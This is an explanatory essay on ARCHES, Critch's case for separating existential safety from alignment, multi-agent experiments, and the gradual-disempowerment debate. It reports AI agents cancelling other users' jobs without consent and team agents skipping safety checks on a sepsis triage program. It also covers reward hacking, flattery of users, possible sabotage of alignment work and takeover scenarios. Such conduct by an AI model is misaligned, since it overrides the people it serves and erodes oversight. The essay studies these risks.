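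The multiplicity thesis is that incentives to add stakeholders and systems will probably exist soon after someone finds a way for a single stakeholder to delegate effectively to a single powerful system. Outside interest and internal disagreements add stakeholders, while sales and imitation add systems. Because the thesis is about incentives, a government ban on copying might prevent the outcome without refuting the thesis.

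If the thesis is right, progress on single/single delegation can do harm as well as good. It helps researchers who study the more complicated cases, but companies may also use it to release many systems, each serving a different customer, before anyone understands how those systems will interact. Society usually learns from premature releases, but it could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

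Critch and Krueger set out three views on whether single/single research is enough. On the optimistic view, people with good single/single methods could coordinate their use through non-technical means such as treaties. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Engineers also agreed on the internet's basic protocols through a community with no formal hierarchy.

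The pessimistic view is that people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. The trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders had worked out how such weapons changed warfare. Critch and Krueger also imagined that half of humanity suddenly became able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution and attempts to seize power could speed up too.

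These precedents are inconclusive. Governments had years to respond to the damage to the ozone layer, while the flash crash was over within a day. The market largely recovered in that time, so the crash is a better example of surprise than of irreversible harm.

Critch and Krueger thought it wise to work on multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world became unstable enough to need the results. They presented this precautionary view as a value judgment, not a forecast. It is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much effort the work deserves. They also wrote that if researchers can't solve the single/single problem, the more complicated cases are very unlikely to go well. Someone could therefore accept the precautionary view and still spend a career on single/single research.

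### The 29 directions

The table shows how the directions in ARCHES fall across the four cases and three capabilities.

| Case | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single (12) | Transparency and explainability; calibrated confidence reports; formal verification; AI-assisted deliberation; models of bounded rationality | Preference learning; human belief inference; human cognitive models | Shutdown and handoff methods; corrigibility (accepting correction); deference to humans; models of open-source equilibria |
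| Single/multi (8) | Rigorous coordination models; interpretable machine language; relationship taxonomy and detection; interpretable hierarchical reporting | Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning; purpose inheritance; human-compatible ethics learning; self-indication uncertainty | None |
| Multi/single (5) | Privacy for operating committees | Modeling committee deliberation; moderating belief disagreements; resolving planning disagreements | Shareable execution control |
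| Multi/multi (4) | Capacity oversight criteria | Social contract learning | Reimplementation security; human-compatible equilibria |

Critch and Krueger listed each direction under the simplest case to which it applied, so more of the research concerns groups than the numbers show. Transparency, for example, appears under single/single but is useful in all four cases.

ARCHES identifies problems in single/multi control but no research direction to recommend. One problem is that a shutdown procedure may be safe when one system uses it but unsafe when all of them use it at once, just as a hospital can manage when one doctor calls in sick but not when every doctor does.

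Some directions conflict. The direction on privacy aims to let a committee overseeing an AI system discuss shutting it down without the system finding out. The direction on committee deliberation would have the system model those same discussions so that it could serve the committee better.

### Single/single: preference learning

Preference learning is the attempt to make an AI system act on what people want when they can't fully spell it out. Critch and Krueger borrowed Bostrom's example of a superintelligent factory manager told to make as many paperclips as possible. Nobody wants it to fill a sphere two light-years across with paperclips, but if it makes none, its owner will replace it with a system that does. It has to balance obeying literally with using its own judgment. Developers who get this wrong might deploy an unsurvivable system, believing it was aligned.

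Writing the goal down as a score can lead to reward hacking, as when a system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches what a person does and works out which goals would explain it. This can go wrong when people make mistakes, because a system that doesn't allow for false beliefs will infer that someone who failed at a task wanted to fail.

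In a cooperative version of the method, the person and the robot both know that the robot is trying to learn the person's goal, so the robot can interpret the person's actions as deliberate lessons. However, Milli and Dragan, whose 2019 study ARCHES cites, found that robots were more robust when they took people's actions literally, even when the people were trying to teach.

The main side effect Critch and Krueger foresaw is manipulation. A system or institution that knows exactly what people want could satisfy their short-term wishes, gain their trust and then exploit it. They also warned that better single/single methods of any kind might make competing developers more willing to deploy powerful systems.

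### Single/multi: hierarchical reporting

Hierarchical reporting is meant to keep people informed when AI systems do business with each other, as in ARCHES's machine economy, and the side effects of that business add up. Governments have relied for oversight partly on the documents people produce in doing business. Without an equivalent for machines, a country would have to slow its AI systems down so that people could follow them, or give up oversight for quick profits.

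Critch and Krueger wanted oversight to become easy enough to remove that temptation. They suggested using AI systems as middle managers that summarize the work below them for people or other systems. The number of systems under supervision then grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every manager can supervise ten others, three layers below the person at the top are enough to reach 1,000 systems.

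Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, had already studied hierarchies in which high-level learners direct lower-level ones. Critch and Krueger proposed treating the levels as separate agents and requiring the reports between them to be readable by humans. However, they did not know how to ensure that the reports would be accurate rather than just plausible.

An institution might also build the hierarchy but leave the people out of it, to save time or avoid accountability. The research would then have made the institution's systems more capable without making them safer.

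### Multi/single: moderating disagreements about facts

Two rival developers may each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. Critch and Krueger suggested that the two might merge their projects instead of racing, with somewhat more influence going to the likely winner, if an AI system they both trusted could help them agree on who would probably win.

Some mathematical results suggest that such agreement is possible in principle. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their beliefs by the laws of probability, must assign the same probability to an event if they started from the same assumptions and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they can agree within a margin of ε by exchanging messages totaling on the order of 1/ε² bits, which is about 100 bits for a margin of ten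 percentage points and about 10,000 for a margin of one.

Rival companies don't start from the same assumptions, and they are not ideal reasoners. A later theorem by Ziv Hellman doesn't require shared assumptions, but it only limits the final disagreement according to how far apart the parties began. The companies would also have a reason to lie, since the prediction would determine their share of control. To address this kind of problem in the related task of agreeing on a plan, Critch and Krueger wanted incentives like those in certain auctions, where honest bidders never regret their bids.

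A service that prioritized agreement over truth could lead institutions into groupthink. Research into how people change their minds would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

### Multi/multi: when to require outside oversight

This direction aims to identify the resources a research group would need to build a prepotent system, so that governments could require outside oversight of any group that had them. Critch and Krueger wanted a shared way to distinguish computing that is obviously safe, computing that calls for the developers' own precautions, computing that needs outside regulation, and computing that nobody should do. Regulators already use thresholds elsewhere, such as United States rules that apply only to farms above a certain size or with a certain amount of stored fuel.

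Building prepotent systems to find the threshold would be unsafe, so Critch and Krueger suggested starting with games, by measuring how much a program's results against humans or other programs improve with extra processing speed or memory. Eventually, a theory might predict which of two systems would dominate the other without a contest between them. Countries could then use the theory in a treaty to stop either side from gaining overwhelming technological power over the other.

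Experiments of this kind could themselves select for AI systems that are good at dominating others. Publishing a threshold could also lead many groups to acquire computing power just below the level that would trigger an audit. Critch and Krueger advised expecting this and setting the threshold accordingly.

### Existential safety systems

For cases with several stakeholders, Critch and Krueger also had the broader objectives of making it easier for companies and governments to oversee AI together and letting them share control of a system so that they would have less reason to race. They hoped that shared oversight would also make each party less willing to take risks, since a group that might accept some chance of extinction to advance its own political agenda is unlikely to accept the same chance to advance another group's.

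Their most ambitious objective was the development of "existential safety systems". This term covers any somewhat autonomous organization, made up of people, automated tools or both, that exists mainly to protect the public from dangers on the scale of existential risk. Such an organization might:

- monitor manufacturing around the world for signs that some group could soon build a destructive technology easily;
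- forecast hazardous inventions;
- warn human authorities of potentially catastrophic conflicts between states, companies or AI systems;
- order powerful automated systems to shut down.

Critch and Krueger thought some government agencies might already qualify, since the definition doesn't require any AI. This extends "existential safety" beyond the design of safe machines to include institutions that protect people from dangerous machines.

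An organization with these powers could badly misuse them, so countries would demand a say in running it. If they couldn't agree on how to share control, it might never be built. But Critch and Krueger warned that adding more overseers could create a "diffusion of responsibility", in which nobody deals with a problem that everyone knows about.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

By 2026, people were using AI much as the multiplicity thesis predicted. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that agents working for different people already share code repositories, computing clusters and food-delivery carts. But developers still implicitly optimize most systems to serve one dominant user, according to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Risk research had also lagged behind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan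 and colleagues, 2025) observed that other surveys of AI risk dealt mainly with individual systems.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied something close to single/multi delegation. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders with a shared goal. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

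In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to trade lives against money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

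Teams sacrificed more lives than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests on a single agent.

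In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the problem that Critch and Krueger had feared among human overseers. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own assignments, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for those three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

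The most reliable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole product and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

Paliskara and colleagues tested multi/multi delegation directly, using teams in which each agent worked for a different user and the users' requests competed for a shared resource. They compared these teams with multi/single delegation, in which a single coordinator served all the users. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement.

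In the first setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four developers' agents tried to get software fixes into a release before a deadline. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two Claude models and for teams whose agents could communicate. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

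| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the teams did.

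The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can have a good total even though some users lost out. With the meals and trips, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived.

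The remedies also varied by task. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. Having a team leader helped with the computing budget. For meals and trips, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference, but a technical check that made agents read their messages first helped a lot.

### From simulated tasks to extinction

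The studies support the claim that single/single delegation isn't enough. Models that behaved acceptably alone did worse in groups, though nobody had given them hostile goals, and greater capability did not reliably eliminate the difference. Neither study tests the multiplicity thesis, because the researchers supplied the multiple agents.

The failures in these experiments fall far short of extinction. The researchers designed the conflicts, and the harm ended with each run, so it could not build up over years. There were also no regulators, courts or angry customers to step in and stop it. Nobody can convert a failure rate from such a setting into a probability of catastrophe. Some of the failures even look reassuring, since a team in which nine out of ten agents do nothing could not take over an economy. Critch and Krueger worried that AI systems might coordinate too badly or too well,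 for instance by bargaining collectively with governments. These experiments mostly show bad coordination.

The remedies are more informative about whether optimism or pessimism is justified. Several worked well and were simple to introduce, which supports optimism. But each required someone with the authority to appoint a leader, rewrite every agent's instructions or change the shared platform. A company has that authority over its own agents. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, a team leader isn't always available in systems that arise on their own, and rival companies or countries would first have to agree on who could appoint one.

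## Andrew Critch's case for separating existential safety from alignment

On 19 November 2020, less than six months after CHAI announced ARCHES, Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. ARCHES had proposed research directions, while in the new post Critch rated ten existing fields. He opened by arguing that people worried about extinction had been using the wrong names for their subject. He wrote that about half his motivation was a concern that progress on alignment would not be enough to keep humanity safe.

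### A wider definition

The post defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". ARCHES had counted only extinction. The new definition could also include a permanent worldwide tyranny, if it was as bad as extinction. Critch called this definition "a bit more general" than the earlier one and fairly consistent with Bostrom's use of "existential risk".

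Critch and Krueger had wanted a concrete definition in ARCHES. The wider definition is less concrete because people have to judge which other outcomes are as bad as extinction, and they will disagree.

Critch preferred a meaning closer to the narrow sense. When Paul Christiano asked in the comments whether Critch was trying to depart from Bostrom's meaning, he answered that if he could rewrite the vocabulary, "existential risk" would mean only a risk to humanity's existence, and "existential-level risk" would cover everything morally comparable. He thought it might be too late for this change because Bostrom's sense was already on Wikipedia.

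### Why not "safety" or "alignment"

Critch used "AI safety" to mean avoiding risks of any size, and "AI alignment" to mean both intent alignment and impact alignment. He thought both were good names for things other than existential safety. He compared them to knives and forks, which are both important at dinner but not interchangeable.

Existential safety is a special case of safety, and Critch could see why people might want to unite under the broader phrase. He gave three reasons for not treating the two as synonyms:

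1. The usage wouldn't last as AI safety research became more popular.
2. Existential safety deserves direct attention, without people confusing it with the safety of self-driving cars.
3. AI safety in general deserves attention too, as a principle that most people accept and around which they can form alliances and share ideas.

He gave four reasons for not using "alignment" as a synonym:

1. This usage wouldn't last either. It would offend both the people who wanted to talk about existential safety and those who wanted to talk about alignment, since each group would think its own subject was obviously the important one.
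2. Alignment is a cluster of well-defined technical problems that matter for many reasons. It deserves a name that doesn't secretly mean "preventing human extinction".
3. Researchers can also define existential safety technically, and it deserves a name that doesn't secretly mean getting systems to do what the user asks.
4. Progress on alignment doesn't automatically help with existential safety. People who treat the terms as synonyms will be slower to notice when a solution to the first creates new problems for the second.

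Some people already used "alignment" more broadly, to mean the whole effort to make AI compatible with human values. Critch agreed that this effort needed a name, but thought that in democracies "AI governance" was basically about the same problem. He suggested "humanitarian AI governance" for the kind that benefits most or all people.

Most of these reasons concern clear communication, so someone could accept them and still believe that solving alignment would remove nearly all the danger. Christiano, for example, strongly agreed that separate terms were useful and generally liked the definitions, though he found "AI existential safety forum" a bit of a mouthful. Only the fourth reason against "alignment" is a claim about how AI will affect the world, and nearly all the later debate has been about it.

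### Why alignment might not be enough

Most alignment research concerns one person using one system, which ARCHES calls single/single delegation. Critch agreed that this was a good first step toward understanding many people and many systems. But he thought alignment researchers were now making a mistake about society similar to the one AI researchers had made about safety and ethics. Most AI researchers had treated new capabilities as a step toward safe and useful applications, and the field had come to see that it hadn't thought far enough ahead.

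Critch had a similar worry in 2011. After reflecting for some months on a talk by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, he concluded that deep learning would take off and that the world would then need a lot of alignment work. AI researchers told him it was too soon to think about that. By 2020, many alignment researchers thought it was too soon to think about what would follow alignment. This parallel explains why Critch trusted his later worry, but his being right about deep learning doesn't show that he was also right about alignment.

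His main argument describes what he called the "alignment revolution":

1. Once companies can build transformative AI that does what an individual user wants, they will be under economic, social and political pressure to sell it instead of hoarding it.
2. As a result, many people and institutions will have such systems.
3. Unless people work very hard to keep society understandable, all these systems will make it far more complicated. People will find it harder to follow important events or to hold the international economy accountable for their welfare.
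4. Events will move too fast for humans to monitor, so algorithms will have to help govern other algorithms.
5. Current law is much better than what many computer scientists would naively replace it with, but it isn't ready to manage such an economy. Researchers therefore need to develop better methods in advance.

The first two steps resemble the multiplicity thesis in ARCHES. Critch conceded that people could in principle avoid the fourth step by agreeing to slow down, but he doubted that existing institutions could manage it. He also thought it would be "a terrible idea" to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

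Critch went further and called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety", because they would help companies release powerful systems sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. He saw two ways alignment might help. First, it could serve as a metaphor for making AI's overall effects compatible with human survival, but the metaphor left out the interactions among many parties that he found most dangerous. Second, people could use aligned systems to govern other powerful technology. He described that as "aiming to take over the world in the name of making it safer", and didn't want to encourage many people to try it.

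### One million operations

Critch calculated how safe each use of AI would have to be. He imagined at least a million events in which a person delegates a task to an AI system, a company deploys a system in a new setting, or one system upgrades another. If each event is safe with probability *p*, the chance that a million of them are all safe is *p* to the power of a million.

To be 55% confident that nothing goes wrong in a million operations, we need *p*^1,000,000 = 0.55. This gives *p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 0.9999994, which allows a risk of only about 6 in 10 million per operation. A risk of 1 in a million per operation would leave only a 37% chance of getting through all million safely.

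Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the operations are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Often they wouldn't be. A million copies of the same program under the same conditions might all be safe or all have the same fatal flaw, and then 55% confidence in one copy would be 55% confidence in all of them. Such correlations reduce the confidence we need in each operation. Negative correlations, where one failure makes others less likely, can't increase it much, because if the risk per operation is 4.5 in 10 million, the total risk over a million operations is at most 45%, however the failures are related.

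Critch applied the same reasoning to harm that accumulates, such as pollution. To keep the total harm from a million operations below 100 units, each operation must cause less than 0.0001 units on average. His post gives 0.00001, apparently a slip.

The calculation is a good argument against settling for systems that are almost always safe. It doesn't favor existential safety research over alignment research, though, because better alignment is one way to make each operation safer.

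### Ten research areas

Because Critch thought alignment wasn't enough, he suggested that computer scientists prepare for "governance demands". These are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society, such as "AI technology should be fair" or "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Lawmakers and professional bodies rarely require something that looks impossible. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if they are one year away or already exist. Researchers can therefore make a demand more legitimate by starting to solve the technical problem early. Critch added that they shouldn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

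He then scored ten fields out of 10. In the table, "zero" means that the simplest case the field covers involves no human.

| Field | What it studies | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 |
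| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents that interact | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Theories of agents and decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Side-effect minimization | Avoiding unintended effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 |
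| Computational social choice | Making group decisions with algorithms | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for AI's effects | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Critch called his scores "entirely subjective" and made them with "essentially zero deference to the judgement of other researchers". "Helpfulness" means how much contributions to the field would help existential safety, given that anyone can use published work for any purpose. "Educational value" means how much someone worried about existential safety would learn by working in the field.

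Critch gave preference learning a score of 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers, so that they could sell products and place advertisements. They already had a strong incentive to fund it. Robustness scored 1 for a similar reason, since companies can't sell unreliable products.

Critch gave interpretability an 8 even though it begins with one person trying to understand one system, so he wasn't simply rewarding fields that study groups. Interpretability helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems, but he thought its most important use might be between rivals. Companies and countries that rely heavily on AI could become unable to understand each other. If they could inspect each other's systems, they could more easily cooperate and sign treaties.

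In discussing accountability, Critch compared AI developers with drug companies. A drug company needs certification before it can develop synthetic viruses, has to follow standard safety procedures, and must let outsiders check that it does. In 2020, he wrote, a technology company could build almost any algorithm in a private laboratory under its own rules. He hoped that researchers who worried about AI systems nobody could inspect would start to worry that nobody could inspect the companies either.

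Critch put preference learning at the bottom of his list, though someone who thinks of existential safety as alignment would probably put it near the top. He and Krueger had included it among the directions in ARCHES, but that work had a somewhat different aim. ARCHES looked for research with the potential to help, while the post estimated how much good one more contribution would do.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned the low scores Critch gave preference learning and robustness, on Critch's own terms. He argued that most governance demands will be for AI with some vaguely defined property, such as fairness. To meet them, developers must work out which behavior has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The second step draws on much of the work Critch classed as preference learning, and the third is robustness. Shah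 thought such methods could, for example, ensure within a decade that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

This objection is strong because it implies that the two lowest-ranked fields are needed to achieve what the highest-ranked ones are supposed to make possible. Critch could answer that companies will fund those two fields anyway. Shah largely agreed about the incentives. He had put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future, and said the estimate was that low mainly because companies have strong reasons to avoid such failures. But he was much more optimistic than Critch about governance.

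### Christiano's objections and Critch's replies

Christiano argued that alignment reduces existential risk directly. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than humans. Developers who can better control what their systems try to do are less likely to cause that kind of disaster. Christiano noted that this argument is not a metaphor, the first use Critch had allowed, and involves no plan to take over the world. Aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements. Daniel Filan argued in a separate comment that if powerful AI is as hard to align as some researchers fear, alignment is necessary for existential safety, even if it isn't sufficient.

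He also doubted that better methods would merely speed up releases. If a company releases a product once its combined reliability and speed are high enough, research that improves reliability will lead it to release a slower but more reliable product. Christiano also noticed a tension in Critch's scores. Critch had written that robustness research could help with a question raised by his million operations, which was whether an operation that was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting is still safe when the setting changes. Answering that question is basically the goal of robustness research, yet Critch had scored the field 1 for helpfulness.

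Christiano's other main objection was that people already have ways to combine the interests of many people. A method that aligns an AI system with one person can also align it with a company or government. AI systems that each represent one person can deal with each other through markets and democracies. If these institutions can't cope, the obvious remedy is to improve them, and he didn't think computer scientists were the best people to do that. He considered such reform one of the most important things anyone could do. He also wanted AI to improve faster at tasks that help guide society than at other tasks. He asked Critch for an example of a serious risk that would remain and that technical research could address.

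Critch replied the following year and confirmed that he and Christiano disagreed about reliability. He thought it was roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions to release a product, so better methods would bring the release date forward without making the released product much safer. His reply didn't address the direct argument for alignment. Even if reliability determines the release date, progress on alignment could still save lives when a flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed until after release. Christiano's argument depends on such cases.

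On institutions, Critch replied that giving everyone a system that serves them would be like "turning up the volume" on each person's power to act, which wouldn't automatically make society healthier and could hasten its destruction. He also wanted systems to be aligned with the rest of society, meaning that they fit into it. For that, a system has to be transparent, and other people have to be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise they will fight over what it does, and the competition will increase the risk to everyone. Critch thought this alignment with society was necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

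This reply gives a reason to want transparent and fair AI, but it doesn't show that those qualities are more urgent than alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, distinguished "atomic" alignment, between one system and one user, from "social" alignment, between all AI systems and society as a whole. She argued that if atomic alignment falls behind capabilities, AI serves no one and humanity loses everything it values. If only social alignment falls behind, a minority gains absolute power, or factions go to war. In her view, which problem deserves more work depends on how hard each is, how quickly people would solve it anyway, whether one has to be solved first, and how bad minority rule would be for everyone else. She was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus.

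### Which demands for governance?

Filan also objected to Critch's enthusiasm for meeting governance demands, arguing that many real demands for accountability are unjust or do little for existential safety. Established companies can capture a regulator and get rules that are lenient to them and strict to newcomers. People who know little about an activity can also regulate it badly. Filan suggested that most people would see examples in either the abortion laws of conservative American states or the gun laws of liberal ones.

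Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for establishing humanity's bargaining position with technology companies, at least in Europe. Filan thought this confused the people of Europe with the European Union. He argued that a company already answers to some interests of some people through its board, and that regulation makes it answer to different interests of different people. Whether that is an improvement depends on the details. But he granted that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help existential safety specifically, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias than insiders do.

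Critch replied that he valued the GDPR as a first step. Once governments had a system for restricting access to personal data, they could later restrict what companies do with it, for example by banning its use to manipulate people. He defended research on fairness on similar grounds, adding that people fight less when things are fair. He agreed with Filan's conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

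Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company making medical equipment, doubted that governments needed new research to regulate AI. Medical equipment companies have to document every step of development, and a regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any technical advance. Developers can't document what nobody understands about a system, so research on interpretability would still help, but Holtman's example weakens the claim that regulation has to wait for that research.

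### Failures that no single system causes

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021 in response to Christiano's request for concrete risks. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI systems or owners. In the post's "production web" stories, automated companies trade mostly with each other until humans can't survive. Critch told Kosoy that failures of this kind made up most of the probability he gave to human extinction from transformative AI.

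A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue even if someone interferes with a participant, and it doesn't depend on who plays which part. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives if the people in front change places with those behind. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

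In a much faster example, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each sets its system to destroy the other in response to an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In Critch's second version, humans make the decision, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The system malfunctions and reports a false attack, and everyone dies in this version too. More accurate detection would reduce the danger in both versions, but so would an agreement that made the two countries less dependent on threats.

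Another story begins with software that bargains on behalf of automated organizations. By day 150, these organizations have made profitable deals with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, which makes them popular and discourages regulation. In the second year, some of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each taking about six hours to assemble. Critch wanted to show that competition might produce much the same outcome over months or decades, and didn't claim that it would happen as fast as in the story.

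Critch proposed two complementary kinds of remedy. One is to make sure every participant strongly prefers to avoid human extinction. The other is to reduce the pressure to compete and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. He called both valuable and "arguably necessary", which seems milder than his 2020 verdict on alignment research. He also noted that some self-sustaining processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which firms compete to provide better regulation.

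The stories make the danger easier to imagine, but they aren't evidence that it is likely. The war story is the most persuasive, because both systems can work as their governments intend until one malfunctions. The economic stories need further explanation, since a company's owners would presumably use its aligned software to protect themselves.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that Krueger co-wrote, tries to explain how people could lose that protection. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without human work and thought. People hardly notice this dependence because it has always existed.

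AI could remove that dependence. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received roughly 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI replaces their labor, most of that money will by default stop going to workers, who will have less influence as consumers. A state that taxes AI companies needs its citizens less. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore the public. A state with automated police and soldiers also no longer has to fear that they will refuse orders. Cultures that badly harmed their members used to decline along with them, but a harmful ideology spread by machines could outlast the people it hurt.

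The obvious remedy for each problem may make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, citizens can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Countries that limit AI's influence may also fall behind those that don't. Krueger and colleagues argue that all this could happen even if every AI system did what it was told, and that it could plausibly end in human extinction.

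In a 2024 statement quoted in the paper, Critch gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence in a way that led to extinction. He placed 40 percentage points of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal estimates, and the paper doesn't derive any such figure.

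The paper agrees with Critch that aligning individual systems isn't enough, but it applies "alignment" to societies as well as machines and calls for research on "ecosystem alignment". This is close to the broad usage Critch had wanted to replace.

### Replies to the paper

The discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong revived the disagreement from 2020. One commenter doubted that humanity could lose control in this way if developers could align each system with its user at little extra cost, and noted that Kosoy and Christiano had both made this argument before. Another asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power when companies already make money for owners who barely understand them. This commenter argued that if people were starving while the economy built statues to AI, some politician would surely win an election by promising to stop it.

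A longer critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, develops the objection for each part of society. It argues that people will lose their wages, but some will still own capital, which aligned AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. Machines may produce most culture, but people with money will decide what succeeds. The main countries and AI companies have only dozens of leaders, who would have every reason to cooperate if truthful AI warned them that they were about to lose power. The critique estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

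Most people own little capital, so this argument applies to only a few. The critique acknowledges this and argues that the paper is more convincing as an account of how ordinary people could lose power to an elite that never set out to seize it. Permanent rule by a small elite falls outside ARCHES's definition, but if bad enough, it could fall under the wider definition in Critch's post. Critics who expect that outcome from aligned AI have therefore accepted that alignment might not provide existential safety in the wider sense. They still reject Critch's view of what is most likely to cause extinction.

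The other difficulty is deciding what counts as solving alignment. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that people have conflicting preferences, especially between the present and the future. Someone may want to survive but also want to avoid trouble and keep comforting beliefs. An AI system that respects the second set of wishes is following that person's preferences, even if the person dies as a result. A wiser system would warn the person anyway, but then its developers must decide which preferences matter most, and users may choose a more flattering product.

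The two sides may therefore mean different things by an aligned system. Few of Critch's stories could happen if an aligned system must give wise advice that people listen to, but many could if it only has to satisfy its user from day to day. Another response, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, uses a sense close to the second and holds that even if developers succeed in aligning AI with a given user, by default people will keep handing over power voluntarily until AI controls the future.

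The critique also offers its own best version of the paper's argument, which relies on this middle ground. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell systems that don't seek power but subtly flatter their users and play down distant risks. Customers come to prefer these products and adopt beliefs that justify using them. The critique calls this scenario more convincing than expected but unlikely to last, because millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment for years and would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work. If they were sabotaging it, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

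Its last objection is that an AI takeover might be obvious only when it is too late to stop, whereas a gradual loss of power would give people time to study it and respond with AI's help.

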